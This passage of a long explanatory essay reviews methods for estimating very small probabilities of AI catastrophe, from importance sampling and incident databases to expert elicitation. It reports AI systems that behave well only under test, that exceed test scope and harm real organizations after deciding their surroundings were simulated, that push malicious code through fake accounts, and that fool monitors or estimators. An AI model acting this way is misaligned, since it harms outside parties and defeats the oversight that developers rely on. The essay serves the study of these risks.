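The correction is exact on average if the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can. With a limited number of samples, an accurate estimate also requires the copy to produce those answers in roughly the right proportions. If the original has an unusual kind of failure that the copy almost never shows, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the sample. Angell and colleagues therefore compare many candidate copies and choose the one whose outputs best match their estimate of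 the original's harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

The estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also did at least as well as plain sampling when ordinary questions led the model to flatter or make things up, and its advantage grew as these failures became rarer.

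The comparison is weak for the lowest risks, though. In 10,000 samples, a query with a risk of 1 in 10,000 produces one harmful answer on average, but more than a third of the time it produces none, and the comparison excluded those cases. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and no feasible amount of brute-force sampling could confirm them.

### What rewording does to the risk

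Angell and colleagues next had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites kept the meaning and were not designed to defeat any safeguard. They resembled what 25 people might write if they asked for the same thing. Yet the query risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite.

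The highest of 25 noisy risk estimates tends to be too high, so direct sampling provided a check. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

A low query risk is therefore weak evidence that a topic is safe, because it applies to only one wording. A tester who tries a single wording of each dangerous question could miss nearly all of the danger. The finding also helps explain why extrapolation is necessary. If small changes in wording can raise the risk a hundred-thousandfold, the worst query in a large deployment will probably be one that no tester wrote.

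To forecast the risk of queries not yet seen, Angell and colleagues use a formula that needs no fitted curve. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is 63%. An estimate of F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites forecast the other 70% well.

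This task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller. The 25 versions of each request were split at random, so almost every request in the second set also had versions in the first, and the new queries covered few new topics. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest observed risk, because F comes straight from the observed risks. Going beyond that value requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line Jones and colleagues use. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace the fixed sentences in that method. This would remove one of its main weaknesses, but the line depends on just ten scores, and picking the ten highest from many noisy estimates would favor overestimates.

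### Estimating a probability without an example

Importance sampling fails when nobody can find the harmful behavior. Some researchers worry most about a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test and causes harm only when it judges the opportunity to be real. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of such behavior without finding any input that triggers it. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that even a very careful deceiver would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If so, the deceiver's probability of catastrophic behavior in tests would be tiny but still much higher than a harmless system's, and a rough estimate might be enough to distinguish them.

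We can sometimes easily estimate how often a model produces an output even if we have never seen an example of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but the codes behave as if they were random, so the probability of any one of them is 1 divided by the number of possible codes.

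For a neural network, this means studying its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if twenty internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. One could then arrive at a probability of 1 in 10^40, far too low to estimate by sampling. But this assumes that the features are independent, and the probability rises to 1 in 100 if they always activate together. Features might well activate together in a system that had learned to wait for a particular opportunity.

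Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of words or code and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the most likely continuation. This differs from query risk because the input is random and the model's response to each input is fixed. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model more than 4 billion times on each kind of input. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

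Their importance sampling searched for inputs that made the token more likely and reweighted the results. Their main alternative split each recorded set of activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turned 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling worked better. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledged in 2024 that its example-free methods had not yet overtaken importance sampling.

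These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods perform. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula can't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true values in practice. They retested the methods on the same models and tokens, using a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

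Parulekar and Liu added their own method, which uses multilevel splitting to break one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The procedure starts with a population of simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, replaces the others with varied copies of the survivors, and repeats. If a tenth of the population survives each round and it takes six rounds to reach the token, the estimated probability is 1 in a million.

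Splitting had less bias than recombination, but its errors varied more from one token to the next. The better method depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting did better for two of the three models and roughly tied for the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A safety auditor might prefer recombination for that reason, but it can still underestimate the risk, and Parulekar and Liu say that their own estimates are not "certified bounds" either. Splitting also uses activations drawn from a fitted curve, some of which may not correspond to any actual text.

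The Alignment Research Center has since moved to simpler networks, where it has had more success. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks, whose weights are random. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve, without ever running the network on an input.

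In one test, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 sampled runs. Sampling can't reliably estimate probabilities that small with the same computation, because 5,700 runs would almost always produce no events. The algorithm's advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer.

But the method breaks down on trained networks, and training is what makes a network useful or dangerous. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make specific, complicated departures from the bell curve important, and the algorithm doesn't track them. The center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models. One has 432 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the center would consider even matching random sampling on it a major breakthrough.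 The language models in the experiments by Angell and colleagues have billions of parameters.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to eventually train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behavior is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during training, because a model can lower the estimate either by becoming safer or by exploiting the estimator's errors. The plan also requires a detector for catastrophic outputs, and the Center's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could learn to fool it.

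### How far the results reach

For developers who want an estimate now, the straight-line forecast is the most practical of these tools. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it requires the test queries and the later queries to come from the same distribution. Their experiments guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool, but real users change what they ask as they discover what a model can do. A small trial release would give a developer more realistic queries, but they would reflect only what users ask during the trial.

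The simulated attackers also wrote their queries without seeing how the model responded, while a real attacker can keep whatever wording works best and improve on it. The experiment with rewrites suggests how much this could matter. Someone who tried all 25 versions of the Phi-4 request and then repeated the best one would have about a one in five chance of success per attempt, compared with one in a million for the original wording. The whole forecast depends on the number of queries, which would then be a poor measure of the danger.

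Finally, the forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues stopped there because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much, and they expect the line to hold that far. This is doubtful, because the method assumes that the line never bends. The forecast risk therefore keeps rising toward certainty as the number of queries grows. In the earlier example, the worst of a billion queries would have a risk of 99.9% with a slope of −1.5 and 87% with a slope of −3. If a safeguard actually kept every query's risk below 10%, a test set whose risks were all far lower might not reveal that limit.

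The tests also cover a narrow range of behavior. Wu and Hilton point out that the most worrying outputs probably involve long stretches of text or actions in the outside world, rather than a single token that a simple filter could block. Angell and colleagues tested single questions on models that do not reason at length before answering. They give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and conversations, but conversations would require a simulated user who replies like a real person. Even then, the estimate would cover only the model's output, not what happens when someone tries to use it to cause harm.

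## What is missing from the record of AI harm

Extending tail estimates from harmful outputs to actual harm requires a record of the damage AI has done. Insurers fit tails to their records of claims, and in principle an analyst could do the same for AI by listing incidents, measuring the size of each, and fitting a curve to the largest. Freitas-Groff attempted something close to this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, fitting several curves to deaths linked to AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Freitas-Groff then extended each curve to an incident that kills 8 billion people. The table gives the resulting chance that a serious incident would be that large.

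| People counted | Log-normal curve | Pareto curve |
|---|---|---|
| killed directly | 0 | 5 in a billion |
| killed directly or indirectly | 0 | 3 in 10 million |
| killed or repressed | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

A bell curve gave an estimate of zero every time. The Pareto estimate rises about 2,700-fold from the first row to the last, only because the definition of a victim widens. No curve passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff advises great skepticism about all of them.

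The fit was bound to be poor, because AI probably killed someone in fewer than ten of the incidents. With ten incidents and an estimated ξ of 1, the formula in the section on extreme value theory gives a standard error of 0.63. The 95% range for ξ would run from about −0.2, where the tail has a maximum, to 2.2, where the tail is heavier than any that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for wars.

The gap between recorded harm and the feared event is also much larger for AI than for war. In Grilo's first dataset on wars, extinction is 330 times as large as the worst year. Starting from an AI incident with 300 deaths, the curve would have to remain accurate up to an event more than two million times as large to cover the deaths of even a tenth of humanity.

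### Incidents without exposures

More incidents would help only if we knew how they entered the record. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, while the OECD's monitor lists incidents separately from hazards that could plausibly have become incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the two most prominent databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media. These reports don't include how often people used the same systems without harm. If reported incidents double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have taken more interest.

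*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people report so few AI harms that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Such a bound helps show that a problem exists, but it can't be used to set an upper bound on future incidents.

Incidents of different sizes probably have different chances of reaching the database, so missing reports distort the estimated shape of the tail as well as the estimated frequency. Suppose that true incidents follow a power law with ξ = 0.5, and that the chance of a report rises with the square root of an incident's size, so an incident a hundred times larger is ten times as likely to be recorded. The recorded incidents will then follow a power law with ξ of about 0.67. The true chance that an incident above a given threshold is more than a thousand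 times that threshold is 1 in a million, but the recorded incidents imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000. Large harms that nobody traces to AI would instead make the tail look too thin.

Several researchers have published severity data, but none that could support a tail fit for catastrophes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an MIT collection that held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The generalized Pareto formula requires meaningful distances between values. Replacing each rating with its exponential would preserve the ranking but turn a tail with ξ = 0 into a power law.

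Most recorded incidents are also minor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rates 96% of the incidents with autonomous vehicles as negligible or minor, and only three as substantial. One of the three involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. In another, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits curves to the severity of errors in 21 language models' answers, not to the severity of damage. A stretched exponential, which thins out faster than any power law, fitted best for 13 of the models. An ordinary exponential fitted best for four, and a power law with a cutoff for the other four. But the severity scale had only eight levels above zero, so an error that ended civilization would score no higher than any other error at the top level. The paper acknowledges that such a scale can't support claims about the far end of the tail.

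*RiskNet* (2026) sorts 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fits a power law to the number of reports per incident. The exponent of about 2.53 would correspond, under the usual convention, to a ξ of about 0.65. This fit describes how unevenly the press covers incidents, not how much damage they do.

### A process that changes within months

Even a complete record would describe mostly older systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which evaluates AI models, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, as the time a skilled person needs to complete them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they found that the length of task AI models can complete half the time now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

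The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Nobody has measured how harm grows with task length, but that relationship could greatly affect the chance of a very large incident. Suppose that σ, the typical size of an excess over the threshold, grows in proportion to task length, and that ξ stays at 0.5. An event of 100σ today would be an event of about 1σ in two years. The chance that an incident above the threshold is at least that large would rise from 0.04% to 44%. If σ grew only with the square root of task length, the chance would still rise to 3%.

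Statisticians can fit tails to changing processes by letting σ or the location depend on time or another measured quantity, such as rainfall in a flood model. For AI, the analyst would need to know how harm varies with capability, and even the direction of that relationship is uncertain because safeguards and training also improve. The analyst would also have to account for changes in the pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

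Analysts could instead discard old data and use only data from the current models. If those models have been in use for four months without a catastrophe, the exact formula behind the rule of three excludes only annual probabilities above 99.99%.

### When the worst outcomes have a different cause

A catastrophe might come from something that today's incidents don't involve, such as a system that becomes able to resist correction, rather than being the much larger version of those incidents assumed so far. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a mathematical model of this possibility, based on the theory of systems that jump to a new state when a condition changes slightly.

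The model has a state x, which could measure how misaligned a system is, and a control parameter α, which fluctuates at random. While α stays below a critical value α_c, the system remains near a safe state. Above it, the system jumps to a distant one. The loss Y is

Y = 0 if α < α_c, and Y = g(x) if α ≥ α_c

where g converts the new state into damage. A loss greater than y can therefore occur only if α passes the threshold, possibly by some extra distance η(y):

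P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

Perrier concludes that bounding large losses is effectively the same as bounding the chance that α crosses the threshold, and that under further assumptions the losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

The first conclusion holds as an upper bound, because no large loss can occur without a crossing. The second is much weaker, because the derivation treats η in two incompatible ways. In the main theorem, η shrinks towards zero as y grows, so any crossing brings a practically unlimited loss. In the part about the shape of the tail, the loss grows as a power of the distance past the threshold, so η increases with y. The tail then depends on how α behaves far beyond α_c. If the probability of large α falls exponentially, for example, the losses don't follow a power law. Perrier's example formula, x³ − αx, also doesn't produce the jump. It has no stable state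 below the threshold, and above the threshold its stable state moves away from zero smoothly.

The larger difficulty is measuring α and its threshold, α_c. Perrier suggests that α could stand for computing power, the intensity of attacks on a system, or how independently it acts, and regards the choice as an open question. The paper fits no data and gives no value for α_c. Suppose that α follows a bell curve. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, α exceeds it about 1.3 times in 1,000, and if it is four, about 3 times in 100,000. Both cases would produce the same record of small incidents, because in this model small incidents don't depend on where the threshold lies. An analyst could therefore use thousands of small incidents to estimate ξ very precisely without learning anything about the process that causes the catastrophe.

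### Models that recognize a test

Developers could look for such a threshold by testing systems before release, as long as the systems behave in tests as they do elsewhere. If a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, the measured rate of harm will be a hundredth of the rate in real use. An analyst who knew that percentage could correct for it, but the correction is harder if the most dangerous situations are also the hardest to stage convincingly. The model would then recognize a larger share of the severe tests than of the mild ones, and the fitted tail would be too thin.

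Recognition can also have the opposite effect. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the models reasoned that the systems were simulated. In Anthropic's view, at least one of them, Claude Mythos 5, explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real.

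Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation and ran models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake. These rates may be too high for real use, because believing in a simulation seemed to make harm more likely and because the automated auditor running the simulation actively tries to provoke bad behavior. But Anthropic also warns that models may recognize an evaluation and behave better during it, which would make the measured rates too low.

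The same ambiguity affects apparent progress. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. Only better training would lower the risk in real use.

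### What near misses can calibrate

The disclosed incidents are near misses, which safety engineers value because they are much more common than disasters. Unlike the public databases, the disclosures also include a count of the runs in which nothing happened.

That count is useful only if someone has searched thoroughly. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, whereas the known count in June had been zero. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

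The four incidents involved seven runs. Seven in 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million, but most of those transcripts probably offered no chance of such an event. The first scan concentrated on security tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Its three incidents involved six runs, or about 4 per 100,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK institute that deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

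The highest of these rates is about 14 million times the lowest. Each describes different conditions, and none is the rate for ordinary use, where the model usually has no instruction to attack anything and safeguards are on. Converting any of them into a deployment rate requires knowing how often the dangerous conditions arise in deployment, which Anthropic does not know. The runs also aren't independent, because four of the seven attacked the same target in the same test, and one outside partner built all the tests involved.

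Near misses can be used to estimate how well particular safeguards work. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through its monitoring systems. The filters that accompany some of its released models would have blocked all three, and a separate check on the actions of its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor designed to catch sabotage after the fact flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

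That last result is also a reason not to multiply a model's failure rate by a monitor's as if the two were independent, because the same faulty reasoning contributed to both failures in that case.

Near misses are much less informative about severity. A flood engineer can use a river level that stayed below the top of the dyke because that level and the one that would overtop it are both measured in meters. We have no such scale for comparing a break-in to a company's systems with the killing of a tenth of humanity. In these incidents each model worked alone, stayed on its assigned task and did not try to conceal what it did, so a catastrophe would probably have needed several further steps. One could estimate the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe by counting the near misses that did not, but seven runs without a catastrophe, even if they were independent, would only give a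 95% upper bound of 35%.

### Events that leave nobody to record them

An extinction would leave no record, because nobody would be there to make one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes historical estimates of the worst risks too low. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not to the company.) In their simplest model, a catastrophe occurs in some past period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that we exist, the chance that the catastrophe is in our past is

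PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 9%. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, the catastrophe would strike 500 and leave survivors on 50 of them, so 550 planets would still have observers, and only 50 of those would have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, that factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. Their main examples are natural hazards. For instance, we could not find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck within the last million years, because the impact would have prevented us from existing.

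Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that this creates a bias in estimates from the historical record. One reason for doubt lies in a formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of N possible disasters. If each occurs with probability a and is lethal with probability b, the chance that observers survive and find k disasters in their past is proportional to

a^k × (1 − a)^(N−k) × (1 − b)^k

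Only the last factor contains the lethality b, and it doesn't contain a. So for any given b, someone who treats both survival and the record as evidence will estimate a to be the same as if the disasters had been harmless. Survivors in a dangerous world tend to see fewer disasters than its true rate would suggest, but such a world also has fewer survivors, and the two effects cancel.

The bias reappears if we take survival for granted and consider only what survivors would see. Whether it applies therefore depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence about past risks. It seems reasonable to count it, since frequent lethal disasters would have made our existence less likely.

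Whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference for AI. Four years without extinction give the same upper bound as before, about 53% a year, if survival counts, and no information about the risk of extinction if it doesn't. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of observers, so the anthropic shadow would barely affect the record of such events.

### Borrowing a longer record

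The bound on natural extinction by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall does depend on counting survival as evidence, and there it is powerful because the record covers at least 200,000 years. It's tempting to apply the same record to AI, since humanity has outlived every danger so far. Suppose that the natural extinction rate is μ a year and that AI added a further rate λ four years ago. The chance of surviving until today is

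e^(−200,000μ) × e^(−4λ)

The first factor doesn't depend on λ, so the 200,000 years don't help estimate the risk from AI. The second factor is 96% if λ is 1% a year and 67% if λ is 10%, so our survival favors the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.4 to 1.

Another approach is to treat AI as a member of a larger class whose other members have a record. Freitas-Groff collected many such reference classes for AI more capable than humans. One consists of past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would cause extinction, though none did. For n such inventions, a standard prior meant to express ignorance gives the next one a probability of 1/(2 + 2n) of causing extinction. Grouping the inventions into ten broad categories gives 4.5% for the first ten years, while counting about 90 separately gives 0.5%.

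The comparison with other species depends even more on the choice of class. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk for a species that meets a more intelligent one. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight lowers the risk to 6%, and averaging over about 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

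Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. These estimates are starting beliefs that a forecaster can adjust, and none is an upper bound. The record of other inventions could put an upper bound on the risk from AI only if AI were no more dangerous than those inventions, which people who fear an AI catastrophe deny.

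## Asking people for very small probabilities

Someone still has to adjust a prior drawn from reference classes, and most published probabilities of AI catastrophe rest entirely on people's judgment. When risk analysts have too little data, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting such probabilities from people. The procedure is structured because informal groups go wrong in familiar ways. A senior person gives a figure first, the others drift towards it, and anyone who privately disagrees keeps quiet.

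### From Delphi to Cooke's weights

The Delphi method, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. A coordinator sends each of them a questionnaire, collects the answers and returns an anonymous summary, often with the reasons people gave. The experts may then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing or fall within an agreed range. In an early experiment, published by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last. Nobody knew the right number, so the experiment showed that the procedure produces agreement, but not whether it makes estimates more accurate.

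A stopping rule can also hide disagreement about small probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi-style panel with language models as the experts. The panel runs for up to five rounds and stops once the standard deviation of the answers falls below 10 percentage points. On questions about ordinary events, it had a better calibration score than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. But a panel split between 1% and 1 in a million would meet the stopping rule in the first round, even though its members differ by a factor of 10,000.

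The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private answers but lets the experts talk to one another. It comes largely from conservation biology, a field that *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* singles out for its innovations in expert elicitation. Each expert first investigates alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, then a highest, then a best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to set the range too narrow. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who looks for misread questions and for evidence that only some experts know. They don't have to agree; each gives a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages these.

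*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of practice in clinical trials, reports that misunderstandings can lead experts to answer on completely different scales. This makes it important to find misread questions. Only a minority of the studies it covers considered repeating the elicitation with a second panel, which is the direct way to learn how much a result depends on who took part.

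Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model doesn't. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer perhaps ten "seed" questions whose answers the coordinator knows or soon will. For each one they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth falls below the lowest figure 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bands 45% of the time, and above the highest figure 5% of the time. With n seed questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the model computes

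D = 2n × sum over the four bands of s × ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. An expert whose ranges contain the truth in all ten cases, five times on each side of the median, scores 0.55. If the ranges contain the truth only five times, with the hits and misses spread evenly over both sides, the score is about 0.014. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

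It is hard to test whether these weights help on new questions, because the true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested the weighted panel on the rest. The panel beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Robert Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had earlier left out one seed question at a time and found that the weights beat equal weighting in only 9 of 14 studies. At least that many wins would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke objected that Clemen's test is biased against the weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises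 that expert's weight when the panel is tested on that question.

Cooke's argument is the stronger one in that exchange, but his result is less useful for estimating rare catastrophes than for estimating drug doses or river flows. On the held-out questions, the weighted panels were somewhat worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. For a catastrophe, the important measure is how often the truth falls outside the range. Ten seed questions also don't test estimates beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles, so an expert could have an excellent score even if the events they called "1 in 1,000" happened 1 time in 50. Seed questions should also resemble the question of interest, which is hard to arrange because no AI catastrophe has ever happened.

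### Turning many answers into one

Suppose two experts have been through every round and still answer 20% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 1.6%. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the two, takes the square root and converts back:

√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0158, which is a probability of 0.0158/1.0158 ≈ 1.6%

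The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, the overall risk is about 10%. The geometric mean is appropriate when both experts are interpreting much the same evidence with some error, and the error is as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it.

Each rule is consistent in a way that the other is not. Suppose one expert says 20% and the other says 0.1%, and then news arrives that multiplies everybody's odds by ten. The geometric mean of the odds gives 14% whether the experts update before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled figure afterwards. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 36% if the experts update first and 53% if the analyst updates afterwards. However, the arithmetic mean is consistent when a risk is split into parts. Suppose the first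 expert's 20% consists of 10% for deliberate misuse and 10% for loss of control, treated as mutually exclusive, and the second expert's 0.1% consists of 0.09% and 0.01%. The arithmetic means of the parts still add up to 10%, while the geometric means add up to 1.3% instead of the 1.6% obtained by pooling the totals.

The two rules also react to different people on the panel.

| The two answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
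|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 40% and 0.1% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 20% and 1 in a million | 10% | 0.05% |

The highest answers largely determine the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean can fall thirtyfold if one expert writes 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* tabulates four sets of forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. With the zeros removed, the arithmetic mean is between 12 and about 180 times the geometric mean. Some aggregators also push the pooled odds away from even, on the theory that forecasters who each have only part of the evidence give answers too close to 50%. Raising the pooled odds in the example to the power of 1.5, a moderate adjustment of this kind, would turn 1.6% into 0.2%.

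Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, uses the geometric mean of odds for catastrophic risks that require more subjective judgment. That makes sense for seven people who share methods and read the same material. If some panel members expect AI to become uncontrollable and others expect it to be an ordinary technology, they disagree mostly about which view is right, which favors the arithmetic mean. Clare and Grilo disagreed over much the same choice when they averaged the fitted curves for war deaths. Neither mean is an upper bound on the probability, and the panel's highest answer isn't one either.

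### One sample, two formats

The geometric mean depends heavily on whether people answer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and they may not mean much by the difference. During the tournament the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same sample a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time it asked for both extinction risks as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times lower, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower.

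The survey changed both the answer format and the examples at once, so either could explain the lower answers. The odds format may lower answers because people see "1 in X" mostly in connection with lotteries and lightning. The examples may lower them by teaching people what small probabilities look like or by suggesting which numbers to write.

In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) had already separated the effects of response scales and comparison risks, using everyday hazards. Their three studies compared scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with and without a display of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing comparison risks did not weaken this effect. Comparison risks did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, with less change for likelier ones, but they did not make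 people's answers agree any better with their own ratings on other scales. So both the choice of scale and the lack of comparison risks seem to distort estimates, at least for hazards of that kind.

A follow-up by the institute also suggests that the examples shown to people affect their answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been trying to express that the risk is very low. If the second is true, the number is closer to a way of saying "very low" than to an estimate of the probability. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission,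 said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of human extinction at around 15%.

The second set of answers is not a reliable correction of the first. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in a billion a year, roughly a thousand times lower than the rate at which mammal species typically die out. That is hard to believe for a species with nuclear weapons. People may also infer that their first answers were too high when a researcher asks them again and includes a page of tiny numbers.

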